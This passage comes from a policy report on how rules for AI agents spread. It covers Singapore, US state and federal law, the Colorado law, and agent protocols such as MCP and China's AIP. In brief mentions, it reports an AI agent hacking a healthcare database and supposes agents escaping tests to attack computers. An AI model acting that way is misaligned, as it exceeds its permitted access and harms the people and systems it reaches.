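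Contracts can make a rule binding without a legislature. Shops follow the payment card industry's security standard, for example, because card companies make it a condition of accepting cards. A bank in Singapore could similarly require its suppliers to follow IMDA's framework. This requirement would be easier to enforce if someone could check compliance. In October 2026 IMDA introduced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The testing kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

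Singapore has used this approach before, with the voluntary security labels it introduced for internet-connected devices in 2020. It made the lowest level compulsory for Wi-Fi routers the following year, and Finland and Germany later agreed to recognise the labels. Other governments could likewise accept test results from the AI testing firms that Singapore accredits.

Singapore may now be moving towards firmer rules for agents. In early October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database, Singapore's members of parliament asked whether their own country's systems were safe. Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Tan reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, plans to consult banks and other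 financial firms in 2027 on extra guidance for agents. Finance is a likely place for guidance to become binding, because the regulator already considers how well banks follow its guidelines when it assesses their risks.

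## The United States: state laws and federal opposition

The United States has no general AI law and no single federal AI regulator, so a company selling an AI agent there has to follow state AI laws as well as older laws on contracts, payments and computer access. The Trump administration wants to remove many of the state AI laws and opposes strict AI rules abroad.

### Rules that reach agents

State AI laws mostly regulate either the developers of the most capable models or the use of software in important decisions about people.

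| State | Law | In force | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| California | 2025 law on liability for AI | January 2026 | A company cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | Duties start January 2027 | People can often opt out of automated decisions on jobs, loans or housing |
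| New York | RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's law on the largest developers |
| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act | January 2026 | Bans AI that someone intends to use to encourage crime or self-harm, or to discriminate unlawfully |
| Colorado | Automated Decision-Making Technology Act | January 2027 | Notice, records and human review when software influences decisions such as hiring |

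None of these laws treats AI agents as a separate category. California's liability law probably matters most for the AI travel agent from the first section. If the agent booked a room the customer never wanted, the seller could not argue in a Californian court that the agent acted by itself. The seller could still argue that the customer's instructions caused the mistake. IMDA and the AEPD tell companies much the same thing in their guidance.

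An older law that 49 states have adopted, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, does mention agents by name. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint to draft model laws, published it in 1999. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody looked at the terms. A customer whose AI agent books the wrong week through a hotel's reservation software may have to pay for it. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw that later ones might act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition.

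Payment law is less settled. Federal law usually limits a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to 50 dollars if the customer reports it quickly. But if the customer gave another person the card, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Congress wrote this rule for people, and a bank could argue that it also covers a customer who gave the card to an AI agent.

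The best-known court case about an AI agent is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access to the shop as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a temporary order in Amazon's favour, because customers had given Comet permission to enter their accounts but Amazon had not. An appeals court paused the order later that month.

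If Amazon's argument prevails, a hotel website could shut out the travel agent even though the customer had authorised it. Large websites would then set many of the practical rules for agents in every state through their terms of use.

### How AI laws pass between states

State legislators often copy bills, and the original may come from an outside group. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million bills. They found that over eight years legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of those became law. The study predates the current AI laws, but it is a strong reason to consider Galton's problem, because two similar state bills may have the same lobbyist behind them.

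AI bills also had a common source. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led a group of legislators from dozens of states who discussed AI bills and shared drafts. The group included Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored his state's 2024 AI law. Connecticut's bill failed that year after the governor threatened a veto, but Colorado passed a similar one. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. The Texas bill started from a similar draft, but its sponsor cut most of the duties on private companies. Of these four bills, only Colorado's became law with its duties on high-risk AI intact, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

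Rules for the largest developers spread more easily between states. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to make developers prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Alex Bores, a member of New York's Assembly, used several of the bill's ideas in the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In September California passed a milder law based mainly on disclosure.

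New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's text much more closely. The amended law keeps some stricter terms, such as a 72-hour deadline for developers to report a safety incident. California usually allows 15 days.

New York could not have learned from the results of California's law, which had not yet taken effect. Hochul presented New York's law as a common benchmark for two leading technology states, so the aim was probably to spare companies two different sets of rules. The final law was weaker than the one New York's legislature had passed, but much stronger than what most states have.

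Opponents of the RAISE Act may have helped it to pass. Leading the Future, a campaign network funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, targeted Bores, the bill's sponsor. Leicht argues in *The Night Before Preemption* that this turned the bill into a cause for people who distrust big technology companies and plausibly guaranteed its signing. Ideas from state laws can also reach Washington through state legislators who run for Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law, announced campaigns for Congress in the same week.

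### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law covered "high-risk" AI used in decisions on matters such as jobs, mortgages and student admissions. Developers and the organisations that used their systems had to assess and document the risks, and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how software treats people of different races or sexes, for example.

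Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He worried that the law would burden the industry and that separate state laws would hold back innovation, and he urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. An attempt to amend it failed in the spring of 2025, and that August legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

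Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws singled out only Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, partly on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had taken part in a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026).

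The Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado's law exempted discriminatory algorithms if they were meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. It argued that this exemption violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that such laws force AI models to produce false results. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, similarly objected to models having to "alter truthful output". The law's supporters saw it as protection for students and job applicants against biased software.

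Colorado was already preparing to change the law when the Justice Department joined the suit, and a bill was expected within days, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised not to enforce the old law in the meantime. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Automated technology that materially influences an important decision |
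| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, after an unfavourable decision | Yes |
| Start | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the 2024 law, an employer in Denver using the hiring agent from the earlier section would have had to check it for bias. The new law instead requires the employer to tell applicants about the agent, keep records and provide for human review. General laws against discrimination still apply, but applicants may find it harder to discover that the agent has treated them unfairly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit could delay even the new law.

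Observers disagree about why Colorado retreated. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that people have attributed the change to industry complaints and the federal order. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, adds the EU's delay of its own high-risk duties as a reason. But it dates the EU's political agreement on the delay to May 2026, too late to have prompted the committee whose report Colorado's legislators followed. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, and that proposal could have had some influence.

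Doubts about the law itself best explain its replacement, which both parties supported. The governor voiced doubts on the day he signed the law, and the postponement came four months before Trump's order. Even Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

Federal pressure probably influenced what Colorado's replacement law left out. The new law drops the discrimination duty that the Justice Department attacked and, as Chee notes, avoids mentioning discrimination. The pressure meets the tests for coercion that Simmons and colleagues set out, because the actor, its aim and its threats are all on record. But Colorado, unlike Canada with its digital tax, had been trying to change its law for two years.

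Competition for business is harder to separate from these doubts, because one of them was the fear of losing companies. The data company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, but did not give the AI law as its reason. The law never took effect, so nobody could measure its impact on investment. Colorado's rivals had no equivalent law to weaken, so this was not a race to the bottom in the usual sense. Colorado looks more like the small cities in Shipan and Volden's study, which held back from smoking rules until their neighbours had them, except that Colorado went first and backed down when no other state joined it.

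### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025, Republicans tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. They were trying again in November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

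Trump then signed the December executive order. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, it relies on indirect methods. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, for example on the grounds that their laws interfere with commerce between states. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and it threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March the White House published a plan for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would rely on existing agencies and industry standards.

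The administration argues that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and that slowing them down would help China. Its allies in the industry add that regulation protects large companies from smaller rivals. Critics reply that the order overrides the choices of voters in both Republican and Democratic states, "from California to South Dakota" (Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). They also object to removing state protections before Congress has replaced them.

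New York's decision to borrow California's text suggests that states can reduce the differences between their laws themselves, but other states are not required to do the same. The administration's concern about burdens is weaker for laws like California's and New York's, whose main duties apply only to the few largest developers.

The litigation has had little direct effect. The Justice Department joined one suit against a law that Colorado was already replacing, and did not tell Axios whether the suit was part of the task force's work. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, suggests that more cases could follow because attempts to pass a pre-emption law had failed. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage state legislators from proposing laws, though such decisions leave no record.

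Three 2026 proposals in Congress combined pre-emption with new federal duties.

| Proposal | Date | Federal duties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development |
| FRONTIER Act | July | Transparency, outside audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | Uniform national standards |
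| Senate draft | September | Duty of care; government power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan also backed, separated the part on the most advanced models from the larger bill. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached a vote of the full House.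 The Senate draft went furthest, because it would let the government stop a model's release, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The effect on state rules for agents depends largely on how Congress words the pre-emption. The June draft would have frozen state laws about *developing* AI, a scope that GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also reports. Colorado's new law is about *using* software to make decisions, so it might have survived. A state rule that agents must ask before spending money would be harder to classify, because the state would call it a rule on use and a developer might argue that it dictates how to build the product.

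### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption of state laws.

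Trump would still have to sign it. If he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. By Hashim's count, that would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, which is far harder than finding four. Hashim thinks Trump could be persuaded, because he dislikes losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. This is possible, but two weeks later Trump was still promising to resist regulation.

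Democrats also disagree with one another. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrats won, with little consensus on AI. It is also unclear how much voters wanted AI laws. In an exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim believes AI decided few votes outside local races. Voters may have been thinking more about electricity bills than agents. Trahan (2026), however, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

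Narrower pre-emption would let states keep regulating. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections even if the elections lead to a federal standard. The most likely federal law would cover the models inside agents and leave states to regulate what agents may do for customers.

### Pressure on AI rules abroad

The administration opposes foreign AI rules for much the same reasons it opposes state ones. It sees them as a burden on American companies and an opportunity for China. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI.

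Washington has been less successful against AI rules than against digital taxes. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code that July, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Meta refused. This weakened Washington's case, because most of the companies it was defending had accepted the rules. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's later offer on steel tariffs did not stop the Commission from enforcing its rules for these models on time.

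The United States also has a harder time threatening countries over AI rules than over digital taxes, because an AI law usually covers the country's own companies too and its cost to American sellers is difficult to estimate. The United States could put strong pressure on other countries by withholding the advanced chips they need. But its chip controls are aimed mainly at slowing China's AI development, and it has not publicly made chip sales to a friendly country depend on weaker AI rules.

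What the United States does at home may influence other governments more than its threats do. Chile's government, for example, turned away from a European-style bill without citing any American threat. If Congress passed a strict law, other governments would have a different example to follow, and the United States could hardly punish them for requiring audits that its own law also required.

### Shenzhen and the prospects for an agreement

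Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, took opposing positions on AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also promised to oppose regulation that would stifle it. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

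News agencies differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposed. IANS, an Indian agency, quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would include strict American laws. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes him as opposing "globalist" efforts, and Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish equivalent. He more likely said "globalist", given the two matching reports and the audience. Opposing only "globalist" regulation leaves room for a domestic law or a deal with a single country.

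Such a deal would probably be modest. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders had already agreed earlier in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks. The Chinese ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no agreed mechanism. This suggests there was none, since Beijing would have had good reason to announce one. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had made the same appeal at the White House in September, and that Trump resisted curbs there too.

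China has its own reasons to ask for cooperation. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and common standards would help Chinese companies sell agents abroad. The United States was meanwhile tightening its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. One consultant told Ng that the two governments could make progress more easily on farm trade than on AI. They are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

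The EU hopes that Trump's defeat in the midterms will make a wider pact possible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for global AI rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss them with the new Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again, which is the strongest reply to the American view that each country can manage the risks alone.

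Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which financial regulators have coordinated since the 2008 crisis. That body cannot bind its members, so Washington might find a similar one for AI easier to accept. Agents would be a natural subject for the new board, because an agent that escapes a test in one country can attack computers in another within minutes.

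A binding treaty is much less likely while Trump is president. Only the president can submit one to the Senate, where it needs two-thirds of the votes. Congress could bring American rules closer to the EU's without a treaty by requiring the same kinds of audits and incident reports from the same few developers.

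## Technical standards and protocols for agents

A law can require an agent to stay within its user's instructions, but software has to carry those instructions from the user to the agent and on to a hotel or a bank. Programs do this using protocols, which are shared rules for the messages they exchange. If services everywhere accept the same protocol, a company can build one agent and adjust it to each country's law. Companies could need separate products for China and the West, even where the laws agree, if services there accept different protocols.

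### One booking, step by step

Suppose the consultant in Paris asks the travel agent for three nights in Shanghai, and that both the agent and the hotel use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. MCP gives agents a standard way to find and use outside tools and data. It relies on an older standard, OAuth, for permissions, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The booking could run as follows:

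1. The agent finds the hotel chain's MCP server, a program that lists what agents can do there, such as search for rooms and book one.
2. The server asks for proof that the agent acts for a customer. The consultant's browser opens the chain's own login page and she signs in there, so the agent never sees her password.
3. She approves the request, and the chain issues an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key card. It might allow one booking of up to 600 euros and expire after an hour.
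4. The agent sends the booking request with the token attached, and the server checks the token before it books the room.
5. The seller and the hotel each log the request, the permission behind it and the result.

Different legal duties depend on each step.

| Step | Duties that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Finding the service | In the EU, the agent has to disclose that it is AI if a person answers, but not if it only contacts another machine |
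| Proving whom it acts for | Contract and payment law, which determine whether the customer must pay for the booking |
| Receiving permission | The GDPR's limits on using more personal data than the task needs; the limits on agents' decisions that China's policy calls for |
| Acting | Human oversight of high-risk systems in the EU; any rule that a person must approve a payment |
| Leaving a record | In the EU, automatic logs for high-risk systems, which the organisation using the system generally has to keep for at least six months |

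The Agentic AI Foundation, which now runs MCP, describes the EU's disclosure and logging duties in its advice to developers. EU payment law usually requires a customer who pays online to approve the exact amount and the payee, so a token that let the agent spend freely would not be enough.

Many agents skip parts of this procedure. *Back to the Future*, by engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. The hotel then can't tell the agent from the customer, and its log will show that she made the booking herself. Many tokens also work for anyone who steals them, and many grant broad access instead of permission for a single task. Extensions to OAuth address theft by tying a token to a secret key that only the agent holds, and broad access by specifying in detail what the token allows.

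The NIST engineers think existing standards can handle much of this inside companies, which control their own agents. Consumer agents are harder because a hotel, for example, has no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. Work on linking an agent's credentials to its user is at an early stage, so a legislature that wanted to require this today would have few finished standards to cite. Asking the customer to approve every step does not solve the problem, because it invites the careless approvals that IMDA warns about.

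### Who is writing the standards

| Effort | Who runs it | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | How agents find and use tools and data | In wide use; voluntary |
| Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP) | Chinese government and standards bodies | Identity, registration, discovery, cooperation and use of tools | Published as guidance; officials plan to make the identity code mandatory |
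| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Support for industry standards; research on security and identity | Early papers; no finished guide on agent identity |
| Standards for the AI Act | European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | How to manage, test and document high-risk AI | Target for completion is the end of 2026 |

Anthropic gave its MCP protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software and also looks after A2A, a protocol from Google that lets agents talk to one another. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists eight top-tier founding members, all American, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each pays $350,000, and second-tier members pay $200,000, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic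 AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*.

In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Huawei and Lenovo had joined its second membership tier. They were the foundation's first Chinese members, according to tech360.tv. Alibaba followed in August, when the foundation had 247 members (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology argues that MCP and A2A do not fully meet the industry's needs. Its *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) describes AIP, in which a registration service verifies each agent, gives it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the service can later suspend or revoke. MCP does not require agents to register with a central body, so each service decides whom to trust.

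The seven AIP documents are only guidance for now. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that officials plan to make the identity code mandatory after pilot tests but gave no date. SESEC expects that every agent operating in China may soon need a code, and that China will later propose its protocols to international standards bodies.

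China is also preparing a mandatory security standard for agents. A plan dated 27 June 2026 gives the drafters, who include the state-owned operator China Mobile, 18 months to finish, so the standard is due around the end of 2027. The plan is in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which also commissions an English version.

NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-written standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim. The identity project will start with agents that companies use internally, where companies have more control. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so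 the project will not at first cover a stranger's AI travel agent contacting a hotel.

The project has so far produced a concept paper, the August post on weak practices and an October post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Its main planned product, a practice guide with working examples, does not appear to be out yet. In September Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), and the NIST centre behind the initiative has changed its initials from CAISI to CAISSI.

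**European standards.** CEN and CENELEC write standards for high-risk systems as a whole, not for the messages between agents. Their seven main drafts cover subjects such as risk management, bias, cybersecurity and human oversight. To save time, six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a successful public vote, according to Nannini and colleagues. This haste has left gaps in the coverage of agents. Researchers published their main surveys of attacks on agents after the cybersecurity drafters had finished, and Nannini and colleagues found that the draft did not yet reflect them. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a think tank, predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

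### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

In the EU, the main route is a presumption of conformity. At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC draft and vote on a standard, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Sellers may use another method, but they have to show that it is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard. MCP has no such status, and the Agentic AI Foundation tells developers that following an open specification does not prove that they comply with the law.

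China can convert guidance into a mandatory standard without passing a statute, which is what officials plan for the identity code. Other standards become binding in practice because someone with something to sell or buy insists on them, as with the payment card rules described earlier:

- **Procurement.** US federal agencies generally have to use encryption products that have passed tests against a NIST standard, and many suppliers sell the same products to everyone else. The government could treat agents in the same way without a new law from Congress.
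- **Insurance.** Insurers often require companies to use a second login step, such as a code on a phone, before they will cover losses from hacking. They could also ask for proof that agents have their own identities and logs.
- **App stores.** Since 2023 Apple has required new apps in its Chinese store to show a government filing number. A store for agents could demand an identity code in the same way, and a developer who refused would lose its customers without ever dealing with a regulator.

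These routes can make products similar while laws stay different, because a protocol can define a field and let each jurisdiction's law determine what goes in it. The same kind of token could require the customer's approval for every payment in one country and allow payments up to 600 euros in another. The seller would only have to change a setting. But a shared format cannot resolve direct conflicts between laws, such as those over state access to data.

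### What happened with China's Wi-Fi standard

China has tried before to require its own standard for a technology that crosses borders. In 2003 it published WAPI, a security standard for Wi-Fi, and ordered that wireless equipment sold in China use it. A full ban on other equipment was to start in June 2004. Engineers elsewhere were finishing a different standard, 802.11i, better known as WPA2.

Part of WAPI's encryption was secret, and the government had given it only to a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign chipmakers would have had to work through these companies, some of which were potential competitors. Intel said it would not meet the deadline and would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China. In March 2004 three senior US officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, wrote to Beijing to object. China postponed the requirement indefinitely in April. It then proposed WAPI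 as an international standard, but in 2006 members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected it and adopted 802.11i.

WAPI, China's wireless security standard, survived as an addition to the international one. By 2009 Chinese regulators were approving phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhone officially sold in China, in October 2009, had no Wi-Fi, but in 2010 Apple released a version that supported both standards. Most networks kept using the international standard.

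American pressure helps to explain the postponement, but that pressure worked because China depended on foreign chips. After China made the secret part public in 2006, manufacturers could support both standards cheaply, so they had no reason for a long fight. The two standards never merged because neither side needed the other to change.

Mobile phone networks are a case where separate standards merged. China launched its own 3G standard in 2009, but Chinese companies had a large part in writing the 4G and 5G standards, and every region adopted the same 5G standard. By then companies such as Huawei sold equipment around the world and held many of the patents, so they gained from a single standard.

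### Shared protocols or separate systems

The Wi-Fi case suggests that shared protocols with added national rules are more likely than two separate systems, but China's position is stronger than it was in 2004. Its companies make their own models and agents and could supply the home market without an American supplier like Intel. Foreign companies objected to secrecy in the Wi-Fi case, whereas AIP's documents are public. The identity code could still create a similar obstacle, because a company can write software that follows AIP but cannot issue itself a code.

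Chinese companies are keeping their options open between MCP and AIP. Alibaba Cloud and Baidu began offering MCP services in 2025. Huawei belongs to the foundation that runs MCP, but it also helped write AIP and joined its first pilots, as Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. Membership fees of $200,000 are small for such companies, so joining the foundation is weak evidence that they will choose MCP in China.

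Chinese engineers have also taken their ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a protocol for registering and connecting agents. The draft places agents in an "Agent Domain" and their gateway in an "Interconnection Services Domain", and AIP uses almost the same terms. Huawei worked on both, so the two designs probably have a common origin. But anyone can submit a draft, and this one had no official standing and was due to expire on 26 November 2026 unless renewed.

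The main reasons to expect a split are political. China's policy on agents promotes domestic chips and operating systems, and NIST's initiative aims for American dominance. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could fragment AI much as governments have fragmented the internet. Export controls could also hinder work on shared standards. In 2020 the US government had to clarify its rules so that American engineers could work in standards bodies alongside Huawei, which was on its trade blacklist. But Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer also on the blacklist, joined another of the foundation's projects, for the AI software PyTorch, in September 2026.

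The most likely result is a partial split rather than a full one. Agents in most places, including many in China, would use the same protocols to reach tools and data, but an agent that wanted to work with Chinese services would also need a Chinese identity. The company selling the travel agent would then register in China and add a second identity check, much as Apple added WAPI to the iPhone.

| Evidence | If protocols are shared | If systems separate |
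|---|---|---|
| Final text of China's identity-code standard | Foreign companies can register directly, or China accepts foreign credentials | Only companies in China can register |
| Agents that Alibaba and Huawei sell at home | They support MCP as well as AIP | They drop MCP |
| International standards bodies | Chinese and Western companies write a joint standard | Each side blocks or ignores the other's proposals |
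| US export rules | Chinese companies stay in the Agentic AI Foundation | Washington forces them out |
| Government contracts in countries such as Indonesia | Buyers accept either protocol | Buyers require one and exclude the other |

The registration rules will be the most informative of these. If a seller in Singapore can get a code online, AIP will be one more compliance requirement. If the seller needs a Chinese partner to apply, it may leave the Shanghai hotel to a Chinese agent.

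## The cases compared, and a forecast

Rules have taken anywhere from weeks to decades to spread between jurisdictions. Spain's data protection authority needed 27 days to take up Singapore's list of agent actions that call for approval, while data protection laws took 52 years to reach 172 countries.

| What spread | How fast | Main mechanism | What changed on the way | What stopped or slowed it |
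|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection laws | 172 countries in 52 years | Emulation, plus the reward of an adequacy decision | Weaker regulators, wider exemptions for the state | Very little |
| Germany's law on illegal posts | 25 countries with a law or proposal in about three years | Emulation | Broader bans on speech, weaker courts | Nothing obvious; the copies outlived the original |
| Rules for dominant platforms | Britain and Japan within two years of the EU | Learning from failed competition cases | Narrower scope, or separate rules for each company | Lobbying, and probably US pressure |
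| Payment for news | One close copy, after 28 months | Learning | Automatic coverage in place of a threat | Meta's removal of news in Canada |
| Minimum ages for social media | Seven bans in force within two years | Emulation | Nearly the same age, different duties | A French court; companies' refusal in Malaysia |
| Withdrawal of digital taxes | Canada gave way in two days | Coercion | | The size of the EU market |
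| The EU AI Act's risk categories | Three similar laws within 16 months | Mostly emulation | Heavy fines dropped | A change of government in Chile |
| US state laws on the largest developers | California to New York in three months | Emulation, to spare companies a second set of rules | New York dropped its ban on unsafe releases | Federal threats to sue |
| Singapore's AI guidance | Four years to ASEAN, then eight months; 27 days to Spain | Emulation | Gained some legal force in Spain | Very little |
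| China's policy on agents | No known copy in seven months | | | A form that only Chinese officials can apply |

Advice has generally spread faster than law. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the oldest cases began when governments had fewer ways to find and translate one another's texts.

Binding force is also the part of a rule that governments most often drop when they copy it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, codes, strategies and bills from places that host no developer of the most capable models, such as the EU, India, Brazil and Kenya. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions on these subjects were in binding law. Outside the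 EU and South Korea, every provision requiring AI providers to assess risk was in a bill that had not passed.

Galton's problem, that similar rules may have arisen separately, applies to these cases too. Many governments now keep public lists of the AI systems they use, and *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) points out that such lists may look alike because there are only so many words to describe an AI system. The mechanisms in the table are therefore only the most likely explanations, and the evidence for them is strongest where a threat or an unusually specific phrase is on record.

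### Testing the race to the bottom

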